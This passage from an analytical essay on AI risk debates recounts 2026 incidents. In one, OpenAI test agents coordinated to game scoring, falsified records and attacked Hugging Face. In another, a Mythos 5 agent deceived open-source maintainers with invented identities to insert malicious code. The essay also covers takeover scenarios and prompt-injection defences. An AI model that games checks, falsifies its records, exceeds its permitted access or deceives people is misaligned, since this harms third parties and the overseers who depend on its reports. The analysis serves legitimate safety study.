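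Risk can accumulate even if most errors stay local. A failure that doesn't immediately break anything else can still leave a hospital with less money or voters with less trust in official warnings. But resilience can accumulate too. Airlines and power companies become safer partly by investigating their accidents, and when AI helps a bank repair a flaw, attackers can no longer use it. It is hard to measure whether AI is weakening or strengthening society overall. The November outages fit either view, since the work that closed dangerous security holes also disrupted essential services.

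### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case of many agents going wrong together. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine its records for six days. Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI tested how well its models could hack by giving tens of thousands of agents software with known flaws. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The company meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Many of the tasks were impossible because the test's designers had not realised that some of the flaws could not be exploited. Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* puts the share of impossible tasks at 30% to 40%. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat and found that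 they could leave messages for one another. In less than a week, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of the tasks, but they held off submitting it because they expected the scoring software to check how they had obtained it. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have submitted the answer and passed. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days on ways to fool the check they expected. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, mainly to find clues about how the scoring worked.

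The agents were highly organised. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that received them often passed parts of the work on to others. Some recruited agents that had little time left, pressing them to run experiments that would help the group but probably ruin the recruits' own results. Once the attack was under way, over 90% of the 533 agents already using the message board soon joined in. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside the scope of their task, but that it would help their peers. A few agents refused to take part.

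At least a fifth of the agents in METR's sample showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained some falsification. METR found only small tests of tampering, and the agents' written reasoning was always about fooling the scoring software rather than people. But the same techniques could have misled a human reader, and METR cannot rule out that it missed more sophisticated attempts.

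According to IBTimes UK, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and exposed a limited amount of private data, while OpenAI said customers' data was unaffected. The attack slowed on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended for reasons METR could not establish. OpenAI detected unusual activity on 19 July, six days after the last significant attack and three days after Hugging Face had announced an intrusion.

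None of this required superintelligence. A faulty test and a false assumption led to an attack on a company that had nothing to do with either. Contact between the agents also greatly increased the damage. An isolated agent that gives up on an impossible task harms nobody, and one that cheats spoils a single result. Once the agents could communicate, hundreds of them could use what one had discovered, so failures that might have been independent became a shared failure. In the hospital example, this would be like raising the beta factor after the agents had passed their tests.

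The attack fell far short of a catastrophe partly because it happened at a website for sharing AI models, which can lose servers without anyone dying.

### Nineteen actions in ten runs

Later that month, a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, led to a smaller incident. AISI was testing seven models on simulated computer networks. It had given them internet access and turned off some of their safety filters to measure what they could do at their best. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

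Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 to insert malicious code into a public software project. The agent researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to press one of them to accept the code. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of a security alert, though the behaviour had started three days earlier. It found no evidence of real-world harm.

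AISI emphasises that this was a small number of events in unusual conditions. It adds that the margin between success and failure was sometimes narrow, and that the outcome depended on human vigilance where there was no technical barrier. This supports both sides of the argument about whether errors stay local. People caught the malicious code, but a single mistake in widely used software can affect many users. If the reviewer had been tired or had trusted the invented identities, the code could have reached everyone who installed the project.

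The numbers also partly fill a gap in the research on error incoherence, which did not examine whether a model's errors within one run are consistent with one another. Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. Its behaviour would look erratic to someone comparing the runs, and its failures were unpredictable to the testers, but that did not make them random blunders. In the worst run, the agent pursued a single plan through research, deception and a cover-up.

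### A faulty product

In *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market*, Marcus (2026) calls for the American government to impose a temporary recall. Writing on 10 October in response to a newspaper report about an incident at Anthropic, he argues that nobody can trust the current generation of agents, so companies should withdraw them until someone can fix them, as they would a car with defective brakes.

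This reading explains why the problem keeps coming back in models from more than one company. It also has a practical advantage, because regulators could withdraw unreliable agents without first settling why they fail, just as they can recall a car with faulty brakes. But a recall would have missed both July incidents, because an unreleased research model drove most of the attack on Hugging Face and AISI tested Mythos 5 in a configuration that is not commercially available. A recall would do more about the agents that have access to bank accounts and the Pentagon's network.

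The agents in July also differed from defective brakes, which fail to do what the driver wants. The agents did far more than anyone wanted, and they kept at it after repeated setbacks. Their defect, if that is the right word, lies in what they will do to finish a task, so a manufacturer that made them more dependable at finishing tasks could easily have made the incidents worse.

### A careless company

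Other critics think that talk of defective or rebellious machines makes it too easy for people to avoid blame. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects that the word "rogue" treats software as if it were human and obscures more important issues. It also notes that OpenAI apparently knew for months that the agents were using an old wiki to communicate, but did not disclose it. A commentary in Fortune (2026) adds that the language is convenient for AI companies, since people who think agents act autonomously are less likely to hold anyone responsible. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) argues that an error caused by badly written instructions is not evidence of intent.

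Negligence did much to make the incidents possible. OpenAI set impossible tasks, failed to keep the agents apart and took days to notice the attack. AISI admits that some of its prompts wrongly implied that the agents could not succeed within the rules, that it had no system for monitoring the test as it ran, and that it was too slow to reconsider its policy on internet access as models improved. Better precautions might well have prevented both incidents.

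But carelessness alone does not explain why agents took these particular opportunities. AISI ran seven models in broadly the same environment. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. The other five models took none in 44 runs. The numbers are small, and AISI does not say whether the faulty prompts were spread evenly among the models. Still, if the testers' mistakes were the whole explanation, the models would probably not differ this much. In some runs, an agent also acted this way even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly.

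Marcus combines the first two readings. In an interview with Brangham (2026) for PBS, he called for criminal liability for companies that cause harm after neglecting precautions such as monitoring their agents. The two readings are compatible because a court can hold a company responsible for negligence without deciding whether its agent intended the harm, just as it can hold a carmaker responsible for negligently selling a car with bad brakes.

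### A warning of takeover

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, drew a much more alarming conclusion. Speaking for herself, she wrote that, compared with earlier cases, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Six months before, typical publicly documented cheating had involved a single agent that edited a test or looked up an answer. In July, more than a thousand agents were running joint projects that outlasted individual members.

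Cotra's scenario starts inside an AI company. Agents set up a hidden operation on the company's computers and compromise the systems that might detect it. They then recruit newer and more capable models as the company develops them. Meanwhile, the company delegates more of its work to AI, and governments and armies come to depend on its products. Cotra thinks agents will probably be capable of the first step by early 2027, which is a much weaker claim than predicting a takeover by then. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

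This reading gives weight to the coordination, the self-sacrifice and the falsified records, which the other two readings barely address. It accounts less well for the agents' incompetence. Bode's *AI Doomsday Bullshit Is Getting Tired* quotes a BBC report on an analysis by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. The alliance found that the agents took inefficient routes, repeated actions they had already completed, produced streams of incoherent commands and did not cover their tracks well. METR's findings also don't suggest that the agents wanted anything beyond a better score, and the agents' part in the attack ended when their runs did.

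Cotra accepts that July's agents were not trying hard to hide from people. Her argument is a forecast of what would happen if similar agents with better skills did try, and nobody can tell from one incident how quickly the trend will continue. Christiano, who puts the chance of a takeover at roughly even if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can, relies on a similar projection. Amodei's scenario needs fewer assumptions than a takeover of government. A swarm that spread across the internet to raise its score on some task could disable hospitals and power companies without planning to rule anyone. It would still have to be much better than July's agents at surviving attempts to remove it.

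The facts that would best distinguish these readings are still missing. The Decoder reports that METR thinks an investigation of such an incident should establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether the agents tried to deceive people, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes. Evidence that training had rewarded this kind of cheating would suggest that the product was faulty and that tighter security alone would not fix it. Social Europe says that training did reward it, and that the agents rebuilt their communication channels from scratch after OpenAI wiped the earlier ones. METR could not check the claim about training, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training.

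### Unreliable, misaligned or both?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were unreliable in the sense that OpenAI could not depend on them to stay within their task and did not foresee what they would do. Talking Points Memo's *Trying to Make Sense of the AI Experts* observes that such agents do things they should not do "both in the sense of predictability and acceptability". The agents in the Hugging Face attack also acted on a false assumption about how OpenAI would score them.

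By other measures, the agents were disturbingly dependable. Nearly all those that could join the attack did, and the group kept working through crashes and failed experiments. An engineer rating how consistently and robustly they pursued a high score might have given them good marks. This is the danger Rabanser and colleagues described, in which agents steadily pursue the wrong goal.

The agents were also misaligned, at least in the ordinary sense in which reward hacking is misalignment. In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (The Korea Times, 2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu blames companies for training models to maximise narrow measures such as benchmark scores and users' approval. He quotes an agent that acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Acemoglu nevertheless sees no compelling evidence that models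 will escape human control if companies train and monitor them better.

Social Europe's essay argues that the agents had no goals of their own, since they broke the rules only to complete an assigned task. It defines agency as the ability to originate goals and proposes refusal as a test. Some agents refused to join the attack, which seems to count against the essay's view, though they may only have been applying values their developers had trained into them. Either way, misalignment as defined here does not depend on who originated a goal, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to deceive its scoring system.

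What an agent knew can help distinguish a mistake from misalignment. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* contrasts OpenAI's agents with an Anthropic model that attacked a real company while wrongly thinking it was in a simulation. The Anthropic model might have behaved acceptably if it had known it was not in a simulation. OpenAI's agents recognised they were breaking the rules, and more information about Hugging Face would not obviously have stopped them. AISI has mixed evidence on this point and cannot say when, or how fully, its agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

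The two kinds of failure in July, the agents' willingness to cheat and their false assumption about the scoring, would each have done little damage alone. Without the false assumption, the agents could have submitted the answer on the first day. The same combination could cause a catastrophe if the information agents wanted were on a power company's or hospital's computers. It is unknown whether July's agents would have gone that far, and METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of whether they would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

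## Do warnings about superintelligence draw attention from present failures?

Critics call these warnings a distraction because legislatures, newspapers, universities and charities have limited time and money. The more these institutions spend on the possibility of extinction, the critics argue, the less they have for present harms such as biased algorithms, invented legal precedents and agents that delete databases. If this causal claim is true, some bills, grants or investigations would have gone ahead had people talked less about extinction.

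*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, argued that warnings about superintelligence draw attention from present failures. It appeared in Noema magazine in 2023, soon after a group of AI scientists and executives had called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Richards and colleagues wrote that governments can pass only a limited number of laws a year, academics cannot study every danger, and people take cues from one another about what deserves attention. They compared extinction by AI to an asteroid strike, which humanity spends little to prevent because other problems are more pressing.

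They also argued that rules aimed at superintelligence could make present problems harder to solve. A ban on publishing models for anyone to download might stop a dangerous system from spreading, but it could reduce transparency and help a few companies dominate the market. This trade-off would remain even if legislatures had unlimited time.

Richards and colleagues claimed that giving priority to extinction may hamper work on known risks, but not the reverse. That is hard to accept if attention is limited, because an hour a committee spends on facial recognition is an hour it cannot spend on anything else. The claim makes sense only if the risk of extinction is too small to deserve much time, and they do think extinction is extremely unlikely. They argued that an AI would need people until mines, factories and power stations ran themselves, and that people could step in at many points before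 then.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) replies that most of these checkpoints would be little use once a superintelligence existed, because it could make money in financial markets or manipulate people into helping it. This reply relies heavily on the definition of superintelligence. A system that is better than people at everything would by definition be very persuasive, but it would still need time to obtain working mines and power stations.

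In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Price (2024) answers a similar argument from Nature's editors, who had urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. Price appeals to the risk-management rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a one-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. Engineers at a supplier had warned that cold weather could make the shuttle's seals fail, but managers overruled them. Price concludes that setting aside a risk to eight billion people requires an exceptionally strong case.

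Richards and colleagues compared such reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite stake outweighs everything else, however improbable. But eight billion deaths is a finite number. A one-in-1,000 chance of killing everyone alive amounts to an average of eight million deaths, while a one-in-a-billion chance amounts to eight. So the probability still matters, and Price points out that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

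How to divide a budget depends on what the next pound or hour would achieve, as well as on the size of each risk. If nobody knew how to make extinction less likely, but a simple rule could stop hospitals from using a faulty diagnostic tool, the rule could reasonably come first. Richards and colleagues accept some research on extinction, and Price wants people to work on both kinds of risk, so they disagree about how much effort each kind should get.

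### What headlines do to readers

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments that tested the claim on 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or to read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times, to keep the writing style the same across topics.

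Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

| Rating | Earlier study | Third study |
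|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and at the usual 5% threshold three or four would be expected to look significant by chance. The only sign of distraction is the drop of 0.42 in the perceived impact of immediate harms, which narrowly missed significance after the adjustment. The third study, which was larger, did not reproduce this drop. Its p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so if the headlines did make present harms seem less serious, the effect was probably very small. Participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm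 than existential harm.

One LessWrong writer concluded in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in a statement from the University of Zurich, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not *automatically* come at the expense of alertness to present problems. Her caution is right, because a few headlines in a survey may not have the same effect as years of news coverage. More importantly, survey participants can give both kinds of harm a high rating, but ministers have limited time, so working on one bill leaves them less time for another.

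Public concern is also only one influence on budgets and laws. Extinction warnings might worry millions of people without affecting any budget, or they might persuade a dozen officials to move money without changing public opinion, which a survey of the public would miss. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argued that campaigns about extinction had failed to mobilise people for long, and that concern about AI rose more when messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health. It tested messages on 1,063 people. If this was right at the time, extinction warnings competed poorly for the public's attention, though they may still have influenced officials.

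### Money, coverage and laws

Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the distraction argument as two premises. The first is that talk of extinction has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that does not exist yet. The second is that these effects distract from the real harms AI causes today.

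Swoboda and colleagues found little support for either claim. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. Executives dominated policy in other industries long before worries about AI, usually by playing risks down, as tobacco companies did. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models, partly because it did not cover smaller ones. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Swoboda and colleagues also cite a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, which found that AI ethics organisations were still receiving funding and that Google searches about AI ethics had held steady or grown.

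This is a good answer to the claim that talk of extinction has pushed present harms off the agenda altogether, but a weaker one to the claim that those harms would otherwise have received more attention. An ethics organisation that still has funding might have had twice as much, and legislators who passed a few laws might have passed others if they had had more time. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be some trade-offs. Removing bias from training data, for example, might do nothing to prevent extinction. A critic also does not need to establish all four effects, since any one could divert some attention. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments, so the paper does not come from a neutral party, though this does not determine whether its arguments are sound.

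Part of the dispute is about whether to measure how much attention present harms receive or their share of the total. Suppose a parliament holds 20 hearings on AI a year, 15 of them on present harms. After a wave of extinction warnings, it holds 40 a year, 20 of them on present harms. Present harms get five more hearings, but their share falls from 75% to 50%. A critic of the warnings could point to the smaller share as evidence of distraction, while a defender could point to the extra hearings as evidence that present harms gained attention.

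A House of Lords committee warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks and disinformation, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee still declined to rule out catastrophic risks.

Talk of AI causing human extinction was more prominent in autumn 2026 than ever before. In early September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, complained that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" the public and political discussion of AI that month, as they had at least once a year since 2023. In Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the linguist Emily Bender criticises journalists who believe whatever industry insiders tell them and either ignore critics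 or put them in a "sceptics box".

Polling from the following weeks suggests that voters had not forgotten other harms. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the blogger Zvi quotes the pollster David Shor, who found that AI's importance to voters had risen as much in one week as in the previous year. AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime. In the same polling, 80% of voters thought AI was likely to cause widespread job losses within five to ten years, and 64% thought it likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. This agrees with what Hoes and Gilardi found two years earlier, when the subject was much less prominent.

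There is far less evidence about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, treats the effects on agenda-setting, funding and regulatory attention as open questions. Answering them would require records of grants, hearings and news coverage from before and after a burst of extinction warnings, ideally along with records from a similar country where the warnings got less notice. Until then, confident claims from either side about how extinction warnings have affected budgets are guesses.

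### Did talk of AGI sell unreliable machines?

Some critics think extinction warnings do something worse than waste time. In March 2026, Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, argued that people who wanted to slow AI down had sped it up. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. People who feared superintelligence kept announcing that AGI, meaning human-level general AI, was close.
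2. Their warnings gave AI companies free publicity and helped to make them rich and powerful.
3. The warnings also persuaded the American government that language models were critical to the nation's survival.
4. The government therefore insisted on having the models on its own terms, and began to use them in war.
5. Because the models are unreliable, they may escalate a war by accident and kill thousands or even millions of people.

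Many people did predict that AGI was near, but it is much harder to show that their predictions made AI companies rich, because, as Swoboda and colleagues point out, investors had also seen ChatGPT. Some people who worried about superintelligence sped up AI more directly, by building it themselves. Founding a leading AI company does more to speed up AI than publicising someone else's. *The unexpected consequences of Doomer propaganda* (2026) quotes Casey Mock, who describes the AI safety community as the world that produced Anthropic. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) had already counted some of those warning of extinction among the industry's biggest champions.

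The link from the warnings to the government's behaviour is the weakest. Marcus is referring to a dispute that came to a head in February 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models without restrictions. The company was worried about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. *Let's Be Evil* (Hanna, Muldowney and Bender, 2026) recounts that President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and that Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, labelled the company a "supply chain risk". OpenAI then made its own deal with the Pentagon.

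Marcus suggests that Hegseth was so aggressive "perhaps in part" because of the hype. Ideas about superhuman AI had reached military circles. *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Zweibelson, 2026), published by the Marine Corps University's press that same month, assumes that AI will exceed human cognitive ability within a decade or less. But that article does not show why officials fought over a contract. Oman Observer's *The future we feared is already here* gives a plainer motive, that the Pentagon thought Anthropic was demanding operational control over the military. Generals could object to such a demand from a supplier of any useful software. Cutting off a supplier would also be odd if officials considered its product vital to national survival, unless a rival's product seemed just as good.

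Marcus does have evidence that models were not ready for some military uses, and some of it comes from the other side of the debate. *The Last Checkpoint* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that some uses were beyond what current AI can "safely and reliably do". Amodei, who fears much more capable AI and has warned about swarms of AI agents, was using the unreliability of present AI as a reason to keep it out of weapons. Marcus's last step, from unreliable models to deaths on a huge scale, is a warning about what might happen, and he words it as one. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) makes a more modest claim, that exaggerating what AI can do has encouraged its use in war and health care and makes people unfamiliar with it more likely to accept wrong answers. This plausibly explains how hype could cause overtrust,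 and it does not depend on what Hegseth was thinking.

Others accuse the companies of spreading fear on purpose. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru says technology leaders market "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent while lobbying to police themselves and so avoid liability under existing laws. Richard Seymour calls extinction warnings "criti-hype", criticism that inflates the importance of what it criticises. Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026) summarises his argument that the danger also gives companies an excuse to build faster, on the grounds that careless companies would get ahead if a careful one slowed down.

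Zvi replies that if companies were running such a campaign, they would hardly discourage their staff from talking about extinction, and their most worried employees would not keep resigning in order to speak. This is good evidence that many of the warnings are sincere. It does not answer Marcus, who thinks most of the damage came from good intentions. Sincere warnings can also be profitable. Talking Points Memo points out that a regulated slowdown would help the leading companies keep their advantage and concentrate on making money from existing products as they prepare to go public.

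### Does scepticism make people complacent?

The opposite accusation is that people who insist AI does not work leave everyone else unprepared for when it does. The journalist Casey Newton made this accusation in December 2024, as Mind Matters reported in *Tech writer accuses AI skeptics of offering “phony comfort”*. Marcus was his main target, and replied in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*. He accepted that some of Newton's essay was "dead-on" but considered it one of the most poorly thought-out pieces Newton had written.

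Complacency would be dangerous because laws take a long time to pass. If a law takes two years and agents' 80% time horizon keeps doubling every 4.2 months, the horizon will grow about fiftyfold before the law passes (2^(24/4.2) ≈ 52). Agents that could complete one-hour tasks 80% of the time at the start would be replaced by agents that could complete more than a week of full-time work at the same success rate. The trend may not continue, but legislators who had heard only that AI does not work would not know to watch it.

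Sceptics' claims have sometimes become outdated. In a passage drafted in summer 2025 and included in his March essay, Marcus was "hard-pressed" to find any field where language models acted without human intervention. Four months after the essay appeared, OpenAI's agents spent days coordinating an attack that nobody had asked for. Other claims in the passage have held up better. He complained that models could barely judge how likely their own beliefs were to be true, and the most accurate agent in the Princeton tests still had this weakness. He also thought it laughable to expect a solution to every problem on his list within three years, a period that has not yet ended.

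The accusation is unfair to Marcus if it means that he tells people to relax. He wrote in the same essay that society should work much harder on AI safety and that even ten or twenty years would not be a lot of time to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, likewise say that calling AI a normal technology does not understate its impact, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too. The accusation applies more to Newport (2026). *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* says flatly that Anthropic and OpenAI are not able to create superintelligence and that making language models bigger will not be nearly enough. Newport still objects to the harm the attempt may do, but anyone who believed him would have no reason to prepare for its success.

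A reader who sees only a headline about a chatbot's blunder might decide that AI is a fad, just as one who sees only a headline about extinction might stop caring about deepfakes. Hoes and Gilardi's method could easily test for the first reaction, using headlines about AI's failures and questions about whether governments should prepare for more capable systems. Until that is tested, the complacency charge has the same weakness as the distraction charge, since both are inferences about a change in public policy from what a group of writers chooses to emphasise.

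Sceptics also do some good by publicising failures, which this charge leaves out. A lawyer who has read that chatbots invent precedents is more likely to check a brief. Sceptics offer false comfort when they judge the whole technology by a particular failure, or keep citing a failure that newer systems no longer show.

### What each camp asked for in autumn 2026

After the summer's incidents, people who disagreed completely about superintelligence were asking for some of the same things. Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’* (2026) reports that the New York City Council heard evidence from both companies and their critics on 5 October. Coxon told the council that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on the current path. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for more transparency and slower development of the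 leading models. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked the companies who would be legally responsible if a model caused serious financial harm or death, and got few direct answers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had agreed to appear only after the council threatened to subpoena them, which gives little reason to think they were eager to advertise the danger.

The same month, an ITWeb columnist wrote that an agenda built around hypothetical superintelligence could divert attention from insecure products and concentrated power. But the columnist also asked for independent testing, incident reporting and penalties for preventable failures, which would give Kokotajlo some of the transparency he wants. Liability has similarly broad appeal. Gebru wants courts to hold companies to existing laws, Marcus has called for criminal liability, and even Google's witness in New York said that whatever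 is illegal without AI is still illegal with it.

The camps still disagree about superintelligence itself. In November, Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns*. Prospect reports that Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, thinks regulation built around "a future fantasy" overlooks who holds power now. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, was still distinguishing real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims" in November. The institute's *Press Archives* summarise her view that the established field of risk assessment already offers rigorous methods.

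The incidents did little to change either side's view of the problem. Seymour describes the attack on Hugging Face as programs doing what people had set them up to do, after OpenAI had given them tools and loosened their restrictions. The ITWeb columnist blames excessive permissions, exposed credentials and poor supervision. Many who fear superintelligence saw the same attack as a rehearsal for a takeover.

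The demands already overlapped somewhat in 2023, when Richards and colleagues asked for rules against inappropriate uses of AI and more transparency in its development. They also expected everyone to agree that autonomous AI should have no place in the chain of command for nuclear weapons. The bigger change in 2026 was that more lawmakers were listening. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, used to struggle to get their attention. Zvi quotes his account of a September meeting in Washington that was arranged with one member of Congress. About six came, and they had urgent questions.

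Some of the people who worry most about AI also want to change how it is discussed. Gulf News' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* reports that several members of a United Nations scientific panel criticised apocalyptic language in September. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel and fears loss of control, remarked that "someone else can also shout very loudly" and asked people to separate what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate.

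Ansari called her proposals the "top priority in Congress". If Congress treats them that way, legislators will have to decide what to postpone. What happens to any bills on liability and incident reporting would then be better evidence than another survey of readers on whether warnings about superintelligence draw attention from present failures.

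## Does making AI more reliable reduce both risks?

Researchers who disagreed about superintelligence asked for the same technical work years before legislators took an interest. In January 2015 they signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) said that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, announced it as a call to make AI robust as well as capable. The signatories included Yudkowsky and Soares on one side of the disagreement and Yann LeCun on the other.

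The letter summarised a longer agenda. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) used the same four headings for short-term and long-term research.

| Heading | Short-term problem | Long-term problem |
|---|---|---|
| Verification: does the system meet its specification? | Proving that a driverless car's software obeys formal safety rules | Checking a system that repeatedly modifies itself |
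| Validity: is the specification right? | A robot vacuum cleaner, told to collect as much dirt as possible, dumps its dirt and collects it again | A very capable agent manipulates its own reward signal |
| Security: can anyone hijack the system? | Keeping intruders out | Containing a system that might attack from inside |
| Control: can people correct the system once it is running? | Handing a car back to its driver safely | Designing systems that do not resist shutdown |

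Two problems grouped under the same heading may still need different solutions. Bug-free software would help with both. But a method that can check a car's software might fail on a system that rewrites itself, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a formal system from verifying, in the obvious way, another of similar power. Russell and colleagues admitted that nobody knew how to overcome this.

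*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) proposed experiments that researchers could start at once. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both now warn about swarms of AI agents, co-wrote the paper. At the time, they thought that talk of superintelligent agents could make the discussion needlessly speculative, so they wrote about an office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that is faster, or cover up a mess to earn a reward for tidiness. It might throw away someone's phone because nobody can check all its decisions. It might experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket, or wash an office pet with soap because it had never seen one in training.

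Amodei and colleagues expected research on these problems to help against both short-term and long-term risks. One of their ideas for safe exploration is to let a system experiment only where the worst result is recoverable. A drone, for example, can try new manoeuvres freely if it is high enough for a person or a backup program to rescue it. The principle applies equally to a much more capable system, but safe conditions are harder to define for an agent that can break into other companies' computers.

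### Three improvements that could help with both

Amodei and colleagues wanted AI systems to perform reasonably well in unfamiliar conditions and to recognise when they were performing badly. One way to do this is to compare each new situation with the training data and switch to a cautious routine when they differ too much. For example, if a program that runs a power grid met an unfamiliar pattern of demand, it could keep its current settings and call an operator instead of confidently sending power to a region that does not need it. The same mechanism could interrupt the cascade that Christiano described in 2019, in which a crisis pushes one automated system after another into situations it was not trained for.

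Agents have made some progress here. Most agents in the Princeton tests coped with broken tools and altered data formats, though Rabanser and colleagues note that the tests covered only some of the changes agents meet in practice. Changes such as a new date format are also much less severe than a war.

An agent with calibrated confidence knows how likely it is to be right, so it can ask for help when it should. Suppose a human check costs £5 and a wrong action costs £500. The agent should act alone only if its chance of error is below 5/500, or 1%. If it is 99% confident but right only 90% of the time, each unchecked action costs £50 on average, ten times the price of the check.

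Calibration could also help people keep control of a far more capable system if it covered what people want as well as whether the task will succeed. Amodei and colleagues suggested making an agent uncertain about its own objective and having it assume that large changes to the world are more likely to be bad than good, which would give it a reason to avoid drastic actions. Recent gains in calibration are mostly in judging whether a task has been completed, and an agent can do that perfectly and still do something it knows its user has forbidden.

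*Resistance to manipulated inputs.* An agent that reads emails may find one with instructions to forward the company's bank details. The trick fails if the agent treats text from strangers as information and takes instructions only from its user. The same rule might have kept some agents out of July's attack on Hugging Face, since other agents recruited them by message. It would also protect AI systems that monitor other AIs, because a misaligned agent could otherwise tell the monitor to approve its work.

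*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, finds that training aimed at safety reduced agents' vulnerability much more than growth in general capability would predict. Telling agents to be careful does less. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that such instructions cut unsafe behaviour by only 5% to 10% in four sets of tests. It also cites preliminary evidence that more capable models can be easier to manipulate, so developers cannot count on capability to solve this problem.

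### Reliable at what?

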